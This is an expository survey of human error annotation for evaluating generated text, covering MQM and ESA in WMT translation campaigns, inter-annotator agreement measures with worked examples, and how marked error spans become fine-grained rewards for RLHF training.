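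Error types are more useful for improving a system than for ranking it. In the data from Freitag and colleagues, scores based only on accuracy errors put the systems in almost the same order as the full scores did. But the breakdown by type also showed that Tohoku-AIP-NTT was outstanding in accuracy and average in fluency, while eTranslation was excellent in fluency and weaker in accuracy. Their developers would need to fix different things, which they couldn't learn from the total scores.

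The right number of error types depends on the task. Kasner and colleagues used two categories for translation errors, six for texts generated from data and 18 for propaganda techniques in news articles. Annotators also tend to shorten long lists. The *FRSUM* annotators used the FRANK typology but merged unclear references, false links and bad grammar into "other" because these errors were rare in their summaries. Whether these types can safely be merged depends on the length of the text. Pagnoni and colleagues found no unclear references or false links in a set of one-sentence summaries, where there was nothing to link, but unclear references were among the two most common errors in summaries that averaged three sentences.

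## Does marking errors rank translation systems better than giving a score?

Marking errors takes more work than giving a score, so evaluators want to know whether it ranks systems better. Machine translation offers the best evidence because researchers have judged the same translations by several methods. Much of their data comes from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, where teams submit systems, people judge the output, and the organisers publish a ranking.

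Marking errors has usually ranked translation systems better than the quick scores WMT used to collect. But the people who marked errors were often more skilled, and skill seems to explain most of the early improvement. It is also hard to say what "better" means, since there is no answer key for translation quality. In 2021, researchers could still check rankings against the common-sense assumption that a professional's translation should beat a machine's.

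### Professionals against crowdworkers

Freitag and colleagues tested this on WMT's 2020 data, using 1,418 English–German segments and 2,000 Chinese–English ones. Each segment had ten translations, including three by people for English–German and two for Chinese–English. For each language pair, six professional translators scored the translations from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect), and six others marked errors under MQM. Both groups could see the whole document. Crowdworkers also scored translations from 0 to 6, and the researchers had WMT's official scores from 0 to 100.

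| Method | Who judged | Ratings per segment | Places of the human translations, English–German | Places of the human translations, Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official WMT scores | Researchers and translators for German, crowdworkers for English | Fewer than 1 on average | 1st, 4th, 10th | 9th of 9 (only one was scored) |
| Scores | Crowdworkers | 1 | 1st, 2nd, 5th | 2nd, 7th |
| Scores | Professional translators | 3 | 1st, 2nd, 3rd | 1st, 2nd |
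| Marked errors | Professional translators | 3 | 1st, 2nd, 3rd | 1st, 2nd |

Only the professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. The official ranking put one English–German human translation first and another last. Linguists had produced the lowest-ranked one by paraphrasing an existing translation as heavily as they could. Freitag and colleagues think crowdworkers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check.

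The professionals who only gave scores also ranked the human translations first, so error marking doesn't explain that result. Their ranking of the machine systems was almost identical to that of the group that marked errors. The two groups disagreed on one of the 45 possible pairs in English–German, and in Chinese–English the only difference was that the scores left one pair tied. The rankings differed much more between crowdworkers and professionals using the same scale. The professionals also gave three ratings per segment instead of one, but extra ratings wouldn't remove a preference for literal wording that raters share.

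An earlier study, *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020), supports this. It re-examined a claim that a Chinese–English system had matched professional translators, using raters who ranked translations without marking errors. Two professional translators clearly preferred the human translation. Three language-technology researchers also preferred it, but by a margin small enough to be chance. In another test, professional translators judged which version better conveyed the meaning of the source. When they saw single sentences, they chose the machine translation in 49.5% of cases and the human one in 41.4%. When they saw whole documents, they chose the machine translation in 37% and the human one in 52%. The result therefore changed with who the raters were and how much text they saw.

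Marking errors might still separate systems more clearly, as Freitag and colleagues argue. They point to two Chinese–English systems, DiDi's and Tencent's, whose professional scores were almost equal (3.95 and 3.99) but whose error scores were further apart (5.48 and 5.19). However, the two methods use different scales. As a share of the distance between the best and worst of the ten translations, the gap between the two systems is 9% with scores and 12% with marked errors, which is only slightly larger. By the same measure, the gap between the lowest-ranked human translation and the best machine was 58% under both methods in Chinese–English. In English–German it was 20% with scores and 27% with marked errors, so marking may have helped there.

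The two methods agreed much less about individual segments. Their Kendall correlation was about 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Averaging over more than a thousand segments hides such differences. Freitag and colleagues concluded that professional scores seemed sufficient for a campaign like WMT, and that developers need error marking to compare systems of nearly equal quality, such as two versions of the same system.

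### Marking first, then scoring

WMT covers many languages, and some have few or no annotators trained in MQM. Kocmi and colleagues designed ESA for this situation. The annotator marks errors by severity, then scores the segment with the marks still visible. The scale has labels at 0 (no meaning preserved), 33 (some meaning preserved), 66 (most meaning preserved, with few grammar mistakes), and 100 (perfect).

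Kocmi and colleagues tested ESA on 13 English–German translations from WMT's 2023 campaign, 12 by machines and one by a person. They compared the resulting ranking with one from an independent MQM campaign by experienced annotators. The two rankings agreed on which translation was better in 74 of the 78 possible pairs (94.9%). A new MQM campaign that the researchers ran with their own annotators agreed with the independent campaign equally often. WMT's own 2023 scores, which annotators gave without marking errors, agreed with it less often.

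ESA ranked systems as well as MQM did, without annotators trained in MQM. The comparison with plain scores is less conclusive. The researchers used a set of marked errors as their standard, which may favour methods that involve marking. The plain scores came from a different campaign with different annotators, and the researchers could not repeat that method with their own annotators, so they couldn't isolate the effect of marking. The best evidence that marking improves scores is still Hosking and colleagues' study, in which an error checklist made people's scores reflect the errors more closely.

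Kocmi and colleagues also tested how well small samples of a method's data reproduced the ranking from all of its data, which requires no outside standard. The overall ESA scores did better than the ESA marks alone or the new MQM campaign. But this test measures consistency, so a method that always favours literal translations could also pass it.

### Why the marks alone did worse

For each ESA annotation, the annotator gives a score, and the researcher can calculate another from the marked errors using the usual weights. The calculated scores ranked the systems less accurately than the annotators' own scores and were also worse on individual segments. The table shows the Kendall correlation between each method's scores and those of the independent MQM campaign.

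| Annotators | Errors marked per segment | Correlation using the marks | Correlation using the overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESA, bilingual speakers | 0.45 | 0.170 | 0.227 |
| ESA, translators | 1.00 | 0.236 | 0.250 |
| New MQM campaign | 0.53 | 0.189 | Not collected |
| WMT's 2023 scores, no marking | Not collected | Not collected | 0.209 |

These correlations are all low, and the plain scores did slightly better than the new MQM campaign, but comparing the two ESA groups suggests why the marks did poorly. The bilingual speakers marked fewer than 0.5 errors per segment, while annotators in the independent campaign marked 3.37. A segment without marks gets a perfect calculated score, so many segments tied. The translators marked twice as many errors as the bilingual speakers, and their marks alone did nearly as well as their overall scores.

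An attention check gives more direct evidence that the annotators noticed faults they didn't mark. The researchers replaced parts of some translations with random words, producing sentences such as "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense." The ESA annotators marked the random words only 56% of the time, but they scored the damaged translation lower than the original 86% of the time. The MQM annotators marked the random words more often, 76% of the time, but their calculated scores were lower for the damaged translation only 78% of the time.

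An annotator giving an overall score can also adjust for length and double counting, which distort scores calculated from marked errors. The marks still help the annotator remember what they found, but they are an incomplete record. This suggests that marks alone work worst when annotators mark few errors, and that more thorough annotators might not need to give an overall score as well.

### What more thorough annotators found

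Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), mostly at the Russian company Yandex, tested how much the official annotators had missed in WMT's 2024 campaign, which used ESA. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, 13 professional translators judged eight translations of each of 497 English–Russian segments from the campaign. They used the paper's own method, RATE, which has about ten error types, five severity levels, and separate scores for accuracy and fluency. They had no time limit and spent about eleven times as long on each translation as the official annotators. A second group, native Russian speakers with advanced English but not necessarily any translation training, used ESA.

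The researchers then tested whether the differences between systems were statistically significant, and put systems in the same group when the difference could be due to chance. A ranking with more groups distinguishes the systems more finely.

| Annotations | Errors marked per segment | Groups, using overall scores | Groups, using marked errors | Place of the human translation, by scores and by errors |
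|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official ESA | 0.65 | 2 | 4 | 3rd, 1st |
| ESA by the second group | 3.34 | 6 | 5 | 3rd, 4th |
| RATE by professional translators | 4.66 | 7 | 8 | 1st, 3rd |

The RATE translators found seven times as many errors as the official annotators. Their marks overlapped with 90% of the official ones, so they had found most of the same errors and many more. The second group used the same protocol as the official annotators, ESA, and still found five times as many errors, which suggests that the choice of annotators and the time they spend matter more than the protocol. Popov and colleagues reach the same conclusion, but admit that they lacked the resources to have the same people use every method.

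Both of their groups also saw all eight translations of a segment in one task, whereas standard ESA shows one at a time. Some of the extra errors may have come from comparing the translations, a cause they don't discuss. Yandex also had a system in the ranking, but it came fifth of eight in both the official and RATE scores, so the new method didn't raise its rank.

In the official and RATE annotations, error marks separated more systems than overall scores did, which is some evidence against relying on the scores. However, a ranking that separates more systems is not necessarily more accurate, because annotators who consistently overrate one style of translation can also separate systems clearly.

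Evaluators can no longer assume that the human translation belongs at the top. The RATE translators gave it the highest fluency score, 87.1, but ranked it third for accuracy, behind Claude 3.5 and a system from Dubformer. Its overall rank therefore depends on how much weight each quality gets. A ranking that put the human translation fifth looked like a mistake in 2021, but by 2024 such a ranking could be correct.

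### Several translations side by side

Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, changed the protocol so that annotators mark and score several translations of the same document on one screen. They argue that annotators who spot a mistake in one translation know to look for it in the others, that seeing several versions shows them what a good translation could look like, and that they need to read the source only once.

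The new version also replaces the free scale with steps of 5 points and describes five quality bands in more detail. Annotators can go back and change earlier judgements. The overall score remains absolute, so the organisers can rank systems by their average scores. If annotators only ranked the translations on each screen, a system that happened to appear next to strong rivals would look worse than it was.

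The researchers had professional translators judge ten English–Japanese translations from WMT's 2025 data, with one, two, three or four on the screen. Two annotators' scores for the same translation differed by 20 points on average when they saw one translation at a time, and by 17 points when they saw three. With three, annotation also took about a third less time, and samples of the data reproduced the full ranking slightly better, with a Kendall correlation of 0.813 instead of 0.802.

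Annotators were less consistent with themselves when they saw three translations at once. Their two scores for the same translation differed by 10.5 points, compared with 9.7 when they saw one translation at a time. They also marked fewer errors with three on the screen, 1.5 per segment instead of 1.9. This seems to conflict with the idea that a mistake in one translation helps people find mistakes in the others. The gain in agreement may come instead from a shared sense of what good and bad translations of a text look like.

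Showing translations together could also make the scores unfair, because a decent translation may look poor next to an excellent one. A translation lost only about half a point on average beside stronger ones, but some gaps between systems are just as small. With three translations on the screen, 0.6 points separated the top two. The researchers reduced the problem by choosing at random which translations appeared together. The format can also move a translation up the ranking. The human translation came fifth when annotators saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three or four.

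Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations at once. They tested only one language pair, but other work supports showing translations together. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which annotators who marked MQM errors in two translations side by side agreed more than those who marked them separately.

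### What WMT uses now

WMT's 2026 campaign adopted contrastive ESA, in which annotators compare translations side by side, mark errors and give each translation a score. From 2008 to 2016, WMT annotators ranked several outputs against each other, and in 2017 WMT switched to scoring one translation at a time from 0 to 100. ESA was the official method in 2024, and Almaghout and colleagues used ESA annotations from the 2025 campaign that covered 14 language pairs.

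The studies above explain the choice. ESA ranked systems about as well as MQM in the English–German test and doesn't need specialists in every language. Its overall score can reflect faults that annotators notice but don't mark. The side-by-side version reduces disagreement between annotators and saves time. However, several researchers designed both ESA and the side-by-side version, and some also organise WMT, so independent tests on more languages would be useful.

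The organisers also stopped using automatic metrics to cut systems before human evaluation. Kocmi (2026), in *WMT26 General MT shared task*, announced that people would evaluate every submitted system. To make this affordable, WMT (2026) planned to sample weaker systems less and less as results came in. Zouhar and Kocmi (2026), in *Pearmut*, describe one way to do this in the campaign's annotation tool, which mostly assigns work on the systems currently ahead and occasionally picks others at random. Most judgements therefore go to separating the best systems, and the scores at the bottom of the ranking are less certain.

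WMT also uses people's scores in a contest for automatic metrics, which are programs that predict how good a translation is. WMT (2026) planned to rank the metrics by how well their predictions correlate with people's contrastive ESA scores. If annotators share a bias, metrics that reproduce it will tend to rank higher.

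## How far do annotators agree on where the errors are?

Two people who mark errors in the same text often agree that a sentence contains one, but they agree much less about which words are wrong. The size of this gap depends on how the researcher measures agreement. In one experiment, even the same people mostly picked out different errors when they marked the same translations again after two months.

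Agreement on error spans is hard to measure because annotators must decide whether there is an error, where it starts and where it ends. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, call this a unitizing task, since annotators create the units they judge instead of scoring segments that already exist. Two annotators can agree that a phrase is wrong but mark different boundaries, and there is no fixed list of items on which to count their agreements.

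### Two annotators, one sentence

Suppose the false sentence in the Moon answer reads "The Moon does not rotate." Anna highlights "does not rotate" (15 characters) and Ben highlights only "not" (3 characters). They have found the same mistake, but their agreement can be anything from none to perfect, depending on how it is measured.

Exact match requires two spans to have the same start and end, so Anna and Ben score 0. One-character overlap counts two spans as matching if they share any character, so Anna and Ben score 1. Character-level F1 is twice the number of shared characters divided by the sum of the two spans' lengths, which gives 2 × 3 / (15 + 3) = 0.33.

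Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses a label:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Anna marks three of the sentence's five words and Ben marks one. They agree on "The", "Moon" and "not", so observed agreement is 0.6. If both marked words at random at these rates, they would both mark a given word with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and both leave it with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Chance agreement is therefore 0.44, and kappa is (0.6 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44) = 0.29.

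Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Anna and Ben differ on two of the five words, so observed disagreement is 0.4. Together they made ten decisions, four to mark a word and six to leave it. Two decisions drawn at random from these ten would differ with probability 2 × 4 × 6 / (10 × 9) = 0.53, so alpha is 0.25. Unlike Cohen's kappa, alpha works for any number of annotators. It also works for numerical scores, where a gap of 50 points can count as a bigger disagreement than a gap of 5.

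Both calculations count Anna's single decision to mark "does not rotate" as three decisions. Krippendorff's unitized alpha, his version for freely chosen spans, compares whole spans. In its original 1995 form, the disagreement between two overlapping spans is the squared distance between their starts plus the squared distance between their ends. Ben's span starts five characters after Anna's and ends seven characters before hers, so the disagreement is 25 + 49 = 74. If Ben had marked nothing, it would be the squared length of Anna's span, 225. The expected disagreement comes from placing the spans at random along the text, so this measure suits a long text better than a single sentence.

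| Measure | What counts as agreement | Anna and Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Same start and same end | 0 |
| One-character overlap | Any shared character | 1 |
| Character-level F1 | Share of the marked text that they have in common | 0.33 |
| Cohen's kappa, by word | Same decision on each word, corrected for chance | 0.29 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, by word | Same decision on each word, corrected for chance | 0.25 |
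| Sentence label | Both find an error in the sentence | 1 |

Kappa also depends on the unit and on the amount of text around the error. It drops to 0.17 when calculated by character instead of by word. If the sentence belongs to a 1,000-character answer in which Anna and Ben marked nothing else, the character-level kappa rises to 0.33. F1 ignores text that neither of them marked, so the longer answer doesn't change it.

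*MisSpans* (Liu, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement with F1 because span marking has no natural set of negative examples, meaning items that annotators considered and rejected. Two language specialists marked the false parts of fake news stories by comparing each one with a real story. On a sample of 30 stories, their F1 was 0.703 for exact matches and 0.846 when any overlap counted as a match.

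Lenient measures have the opposite weakness. An annotator who highlighted an entire answer would overlap with every error that anyone else marked in it.

### Correcting the QA-FEEDBACK figures for chance

Wu and colleagues had two crowdworkers mark errors in each of 300 answers from QA-FEEDBACK. The workers rarely chose exactly the same boundaries, but they agreed for 83% of clauses on whether the clause contained irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent material. They agreed for 92% of sentences on whether the sentence contained a false or unverifiable claim, and for 85% of answers on whether the answer was complete.

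These are raw percentages, so they include agreement by chance. We can roughly estimate chance agreement from how often workers found each kind of fault in the training data. Of 15,438 labelled clauses, 7,379 (48%) had an error. If two workers each marked 48% of clauses at random, they would agree on 0.48² + 0.52² = 50% of them. Kappa is then (0.83 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.66. The table gives the same calculation for sentences and whole answers.

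| Judgement | Raw agreement | Share labelled as faulty | Chance agreement | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause is irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | 83% | 48% | 50% | 0.66 |
| Sentence is false or unverifiable | 92% | 32% (1,600 of 5,011) | 57% | 0.82 |
| Answer is incomplete | 85% | 75% | 63% | 0.60 |

Correcting for chance changes the order of agreement. Before the correction, workers seem to agree slightly more about completeness than about clauses, but most answers were incomplete, so two workers who almost always answered "incomplete" would usually agree even without reading carefully.

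These kappas are estimates, because the label counts come from filtered training data. Wu and colleagues dropped relevance errors shorter than five words, which they thought were mostly unimportant or marked by very strict annotators. The true share of faulty clauses was therefore probably above 48%. Even a share of 60% would give a kappa of 0.65, so the filtering hardly matters.

The kappa of 0.82 for sentences is less secure and probably too high. The researchers left out sentences whose only error was one of relevance, because workers hadn't checked those passages for truth. Counting those sentences as free of false claims would lower the share of false sentences and raise chance agreement. If the share fell to 20%, kappa would be 0.75.

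The workers were also unusually good. The researchers reviewed about 70 attempts at a qualification test and chose 15 people. Less careful workers would probably agree less.

### The same annotators, two months later

Kocmi and colleagues asked their translation annotators to mark the same documents again after two months. A person presumably keeps roughly the same idea of what an error is, so differences between the two rounds should mostly have other causes, whereas two people may also disagree about what counts as an error.

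| What had to match between the two rounds | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Any part of the marked text | 29.3% |
| Text and severity | 16.9% |
| Text and error category | 18.9% |
| Text, severity and category | 11.6% |
| Text, severity and subcategory | 8.4% |

The researchers attribute these figures to ESA in the caption but describe them as MQM results in the text. The figures must come from MQM, because ESA annotators don't assign categories.

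Low repeatability would be expected if annotators notice only some of the errors each time. The MQM annotators in this experiment marked 0.53 errors per segment. If every error is equally easy to notice, and an annotator who marked one in the first round has a 29% chance of marking it again, then each round catches about 29% of the errors, and the true number is about 0.53 / 0.29 = 1.8 per segment. This estimate is too low because some errors are easier to spot than others, which makes repeats more likely. The independent campaign on the same translations found 3.37 errors per segment.

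When annotators in Kocmi and colleagues' study repeated their own work, their two sets of scores had a higher Pearson correlation under ESA than under MQM (0.403 against 0.189) but a lower Kendall correlation (0.149 against 0.207). Annotators using ESA were also more likely to find an error in the same segments both times. Kocmi and colleagues conclude that ESA scores agreed better than MQM scores on every measure, both when annotators repeated their own work and when different groups did the same work, but the Kendall result is an exception.

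The comparison between groups also favours ESA, because the two ESA groups used the same interface. The researchers compared their MQM group with the independent campaign, which used a different interface and marked far more errors, so part of the lower agreement for MQM must come from that difference.

### What newer translation data show

Almaghout and colleagues measured agreement between independent rounds of human annotation in two WMT datasets. The MQM data from 2023 cover two language pairs and the ESA data from 2025 cover 14. The table gives F1 scores between the rounds, where 1 is complete agreement.

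| What the annotators had to agree on | MQM, 2023 | ESA, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that overlap by at least one character | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Characters inside the marked spans | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Overlapping errors, both major | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Overlapping errors, both minor | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Segments with no errors | 0.10 | 0.47 |

Agreement is about 0.5 even on the most lenient measure, so differences over where an error starts and ends explain only part of the disagreement. Often one annotator marked an error where the other marked nothing. Minor errors are harder to agree on, and they matter more as translation systems improve, because the best systems make few major ones. The annotators in the MQM data could hardly agree on which segments had no errors. Almaghout and colleagues attribute this to the length of the segments, since several paragraphs of nearly perfect translation give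 annotators many chances to disagree over whether a small imperfection counts as an error.

Agreement on the scores was low too. In the ESA data, Krippendorff's alpha was below 0.667 for nearly every language pair and type of text. Researchers often treat 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions, though Almaghout and colleagues doubt it is realistic for such a subjective task.

English to Egyptian Arabic was an exception, with an alpha above 0.90. About 60% of those translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, and the guidelines required a score of zero for the wrong variety. Agreement was high because this simple rule decided most of the scores, so it is weak evidence of how well the annotators would agree on ordinary mistakes.

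### Noise or different standards?

Annotators sometimes disagree because of noise, such as a missed error or a boundary drawn a word too early, and sometimes because they have different standards for what counts as an error. Showing them each other's marks helps to tell these apart. If Ben missed an error that Anna marked, he will probably accept it once he sees it, and neither will care much if their spans differ by a word. If Anna objects to repetition and Ben doesn't, seeing her marks won't change his mind.

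The differences between the two rounds of MQM annotation are probably mostly noise, because the same people did the work both times. Differences in strictness and style, by contrast, are consistent within one person's work. In *MockConf* (Javorský, Bojar and Yvon, 2025), five professional translators labelled how student interpreters departed from the original speeches, for example by paraphrasing or leaving something out. One translator's spans were nearly twice as long as the others'. This may be partly because the translators worked on different recordings and mostly on different languages, but the researchers think the main reason is that one person marks a paraphrase as a single span where another splits it into several.

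Two of the translators also labelled the same recording. Their kappa for where spans began and ended was 0.56 on the original speech and 0.57 on the interpretation. They agreed less on which label each word received, with kappas of 0.41 on the speech and 0.25 on the interpretation.

Agreement on the kind of error depends heavily on whether annotators can check their judgments against evidence. When Song and colleagues had three people check texts generated from data, alpha was 0.810 for incorrect facts, which annotators could compare with the data. It was much lower, and sometimes negative (worse than chance), for misleading statements and claims that the data couldn't confirm. Whether a true statement misleads depends on what the annotator thinks a reader will infer.

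Shaib and colleagues found a wider gap of the same sort in their study of slop. In news articles, between 64% and 80% of one annotator's spans overlapped with another's, depending on the pair of annotators. But kappa for whether a text was slop at all ranged from −0.12 to 0.11. The annotators seem to have noticed many of the same passages but disagreed about how many it takes to make a text bad. This reading is tentative because they gave the overall verdict before marking anything, and because the overlap figure isn't corrected for chance, so people who highlight a lot of text will overlap anyway.

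Measured agreement also depends on how chance is corrected for. For factual problems, the slop annotators' kappa was only 0.18, but Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected measure, was 0.75. Suppose two annotators read 100 texts and each finds a factual problem in ten, but only three of those texts are the same. They agree on 86 texts, the three that both marked and the 83 that neither did. AC1 is then 0.83 because they agree that most texts are fine, while kappa is 0.22 because they rarely picked the same bad ones. Shaib and colleagues consider AC1 more reliable for their data, but kappa is more relevant to whether two people would flag the same faulty text.

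When annotators label reasoning steps, the boundaries are already set, so they can't disagree about them, and kappa and alpha apply without adjustment. Annotators can still apply different standards. Suppose a ten-step solution contains a wrong multiplication in step four, and step five correctly adds 10 to the wrong result. Anna marks only step four. Ben also marks step five, because its result is wrong. They agree on nine steps out of ten, but kappa is only 0.62, though neither has overlooked anything. If the instructions asked only for the first wrong step, they would agree completely.

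### What researchers do about disagreement

The simplest remedy is to treat a whole sentence or clause as faulty if it contains a marked span. Wu and colleagues did this in QA-FEEDBACK because workers agreed on which sentences and clauses had errors but not on the exact boundaries. Expanding Anna's and Ben's marks to the whole sentence turns an exact-match score of 0 into full agreement. However, this method loses the location and number of errors within the sentence, and it doesn't recover errors that annotators missed.

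Clearer rules can reduce disagreement about span boundaries while still recording where each error is. The annotators in *MisSpans* often disagreed about whether to mark one long invented passage or several short false details within it, and both choices were defensible. Liu and colleagues preferred the shorter spans whenever both versions were valid. They calculated the F1 scores of 0.703 and 0.846 after resolving these cases, so the scores are probably higher than two annotators would reach without help.

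Another option is to use several annotators. Averaging their scores reduces random error, but combining their marks is harder. Suppose each annotator notices a real error 30% of the time, independently of the others. If three people mark a text and the researcher keeps only errors that at least two of them marked, 22% of the real errors remain, fewer than the 30% a single annotator would catch. Keeping every error that anyone marked would catch 66%, but would also include everyone's false alarms. If each person notices 80% of errors, the majority rule catches 90%. Majority voting therefore catches more real errors than a single annotator if each person notices most of them, and fewer if each person misses most of them.

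Averaging doesn't remove differences in strictness if strict and lenient annotators judge different systems, because a system judged by strict annotators will look worse. Having the same person judge all the competing translations of a segment avoids this, since that person's strictness affects every system.

Annotators can also discuss their disagreements until they reach a joint decision, a process called adjudication. In *MisSpans*, each annotator compared their own labels with the other's, produced a combined version and discussed the remaining disagreements. Adjudication works well for missed errors, and for false claims when there is a reference text to check, but less well for matters of taste. In the slop study's pilot round, most disagreements came from the labelling strategy and the terms, such as whether "fluency" meant natural language or correct grammar. After three rounds of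 guided discussion, alpha for the sets of labels annotators gave each text was still only 0.37 to 0.44, depending on the group of codes.

If the remaining disagreement reflects different standards, reducing it to a single answer loses information. Kocmi and colleagues borrow a distinction between prescriptive annotation, which asks everyone to apply one standard, and descriptive annotation, which records what each person believes. They place MQM's fixed categories closer to prescriptive annotation and free error marking closer to descriptive. Under a descriptive approach, a developer could record that two out of three people found a passage irrelevant and train a model to predict that share instead of a yes or no.

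This requires several people to mark the same text, and it can't distinguish a minority view from a careless mistake unless someone checks. It can't be used for most of QA-FEEDBACK, where only 300 answers have a second annotator.

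## How do marked errors become a reward for a language model?

Annotators can't mark errors in every answer a language model writes during reinforcement learning. In the best-known experiment on fine-grained feedback, the model wrote about 80,000 answers in training, while people had marked errors in about 3,350. Researchers therefore usually train reward models to imitate the annotators and score the new answers. Some use no reward model and train the language model directly on the marked texts.

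### From marked spans to three reward models

Wu and colleagues call their method Fine-Grained RLHF. They built its dataset, QA-FEEDBACK, from a collection of ambiguous factual questions with long answers written by people. One question asks who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. A good answer names both Robert Borden, who left office that year, and Arthur Meighen, who replaced him. Each question comes with Wikipedia passages that contain the necessary information. The dataset has 3,853 training questions, 500 development questions and 948 test questions.

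The researchers trained T5-large, a small language model, on 1,000 of the human answers. The model then wrote one answer to each of the other training and development questions, and crowdworkers marked the errors in these answers. They first marked text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, then checked only the remaining text against the passages, so no words count as both irrelevant and false. They also marked any sentences in the passages with information that the answer should have included.

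Each kind of error has its own reward model, which works at the density where annotators agreed well.

| Reward model | What it scores | Score | Accuracy on development data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Each clause | +1 if it finds no error, −1 if it finds one | 69.6% |
| Factuality | Each sentence | +1 if it finds no error, −1 if it finds one | 77.8% |
| Completeness | The whole answer | Any number, higher if less is missing | 70.9% of pairs in the right order |

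The relevance and factuality models read the whole answer, with a marker before each clause or sentence, and classify the text that follows each marker. The factuality model also reads the passages. Individual segments aren't naturally right or wrong in completeness, so the researchers trained the completeness model with the pairwise loss, on pairs of answers to the same question in which one left out less than the other.

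The factuality reward model is 77.8% accurate, so more than one in five of its rewards have the wrong sign, as do nearly one in three of the relevance model's. If the development data have the same mix of errors as the training data, a program that called every sentence true would be right about 68% of the time. In the mistakes the researchers sampled, the relevance model struggled with background information that some readers would find useful, and the factuality model often failed on sentences that paraphrased the passages instead of copying them. The factuality model did better on direct answers to the question, where it caught more than 80% of the false claims that annotators had marked.

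### Adding the rewards together

The three scores have to become one number for each token, because the training algorithm, PPO, works token by token. Wu and colleagues give each reward model k a weight w and place its score on the last token of the segment it judged:

reward at token t = the sum of w(k) × R(k) over all segments that end at t − β × log(P(token) / P_start(token))

Here R(k) is the score from reward model k. The last term penalizes drift from the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. P and P_start are the probabilities that the current model and the starting model give the token.

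The main experiment used weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. Suppose the model writes three sentences of one clause each. All are relevant, the second is false, and the completeness model gives the whole answer 0.2. Leaving out the penalty, the rewards are:

| Where the reward arrives | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of sentence one | 0.3 × 1 | 0.5 × 1 | None | 0.8 |
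| End of sentence two | 0.3 × 1 | 0.5 × (−1) | None | −0.2 |
| End of sentence three | 0.3 × 1 | 0.5 × 1 | 0.3 × 0.2 | 0.86 |

Every other token gets zero. A holistic reward model would place a single number on the last token of the answer.

PPO then compares these rewards with its value model's predictions. Suppose the value model predicted a reward of 0.6 for each sentence. The reward for sentence one was 0.2 above the prediction, the reward for sentence two was 0.8 below it, and the reward for sentence three was 0.26 above it.

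PPO also passes part of each surprise back to earlier tokens, including those before the false sentence, and multiplies it by a factor λ for every token of distance. Wu and colleagues tried several values of λ and settled on 0.95 for the fine-grained rewards and 0.99 for the holistic one. If the value model's estimate doesn't reflect the bad result until the end of sentence two, a token 20 places earlier gets 0.95^20 = 36% of the blame, and one 40 places earlier gets 13%. With λ at 0.99, the shares would be 82% and 67%. So the end of the true first sentence still loses some credit for the false sentence after it, but much less than it would with λ at 0.99.

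### Results on long-form answers

For comparison, the same crowdworkers judged pairs of whole answers. The researchers trained a holistic reward model on these preferences and ran PPO with it, then had the workers mark errors in answers to 200 test questions.

Answers from fine-grained training had fewer factual errors and fewer irrelevant or repetitive clauses than answers from preference training. Compared with the starting model, preference training also reduced factual errors, but it made irrelevance and repetition worse. When workers compared answers for completeness, they chose the fine-grained answer in 19.5% of pairs and the preference-trained answer in 9.5%, and called 71% ties. The fine-grained model's answers were also more factually accurate and more complete than those of a T5-large model trained on the human-written answers to all the training questions.

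The difference in overall quality was small. Workers rated the fine-grained model's answer better than the preference-trained model's in 30.5% of cases and worse in 24.5%, with 45% ties. With one verdict on each of 200 questions, that is 61 wins against 49, and two equally good systems would produce a gap at least that large nearly 30% of the time. For completeness, there were 39 wins against 19, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The experiment is therefore better evidence of improvement on particular kinds of error than of improvement in overall quality.

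The holistic reward model was also a weak baseline. It picked the answer that workers preferred in only 57.2% of pairs, against 50% for guessing, while the completeness model was right on 70.9% of its pairs. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that overall quality is more ambiguous than a specific fault. This is plausible, but the two models answered different questions about different pairs, so the gap doesn't measure ambiguity alone. Preference training might have done better with more data or a larger reward model.

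The set-up has other limits. T5-large is tiny by current standards, and the answers averaged about 100 tokens, far shorter than a research report. Neither the annotators nor the factuality model had to search for evidence, because they were given "oracle" passages already known to contain the answer. The annotators also saw a human-written answer while they marked errors. The reward models learned from the mistakes of one language model. When the researchers compared their system with ChatGPT, they did not score ChatGPT's answers with the reward models, because the scores might not be valid for another model's output. Training a stronger model this way would probably require new annotations.

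### Changing the weights

To see how the weights shape the answers, Wu and colleagues kept the factuality and completeness weights fixed and changed only the relevance weight.

| Relevance weight | Clauses scored relevant | Sentences scored true | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 | 110 |

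The lengths are probably in tokens, since training capped answers at 200 tokens. The other scores come from the reward models, so they measure what training optimised rather than what a reader would think of the answers.

Arithmetic helps explain the pattern. A true sentence with two irrelevant clauses earns 0.5 for being true and loses the relevance weight twice. Its total is −0.3 at a weight of 0.4, −0.1 at 0.3, and +0.1 at 0.2. At the lowest weight, the model therefore gains reward by adding accurate but irrelevant sentences. The easiest way to do this is to copy more sentences from the passages, since these are nearly always accurate.

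The researchers also removed one reward model at a time and measured the result on the development questions.

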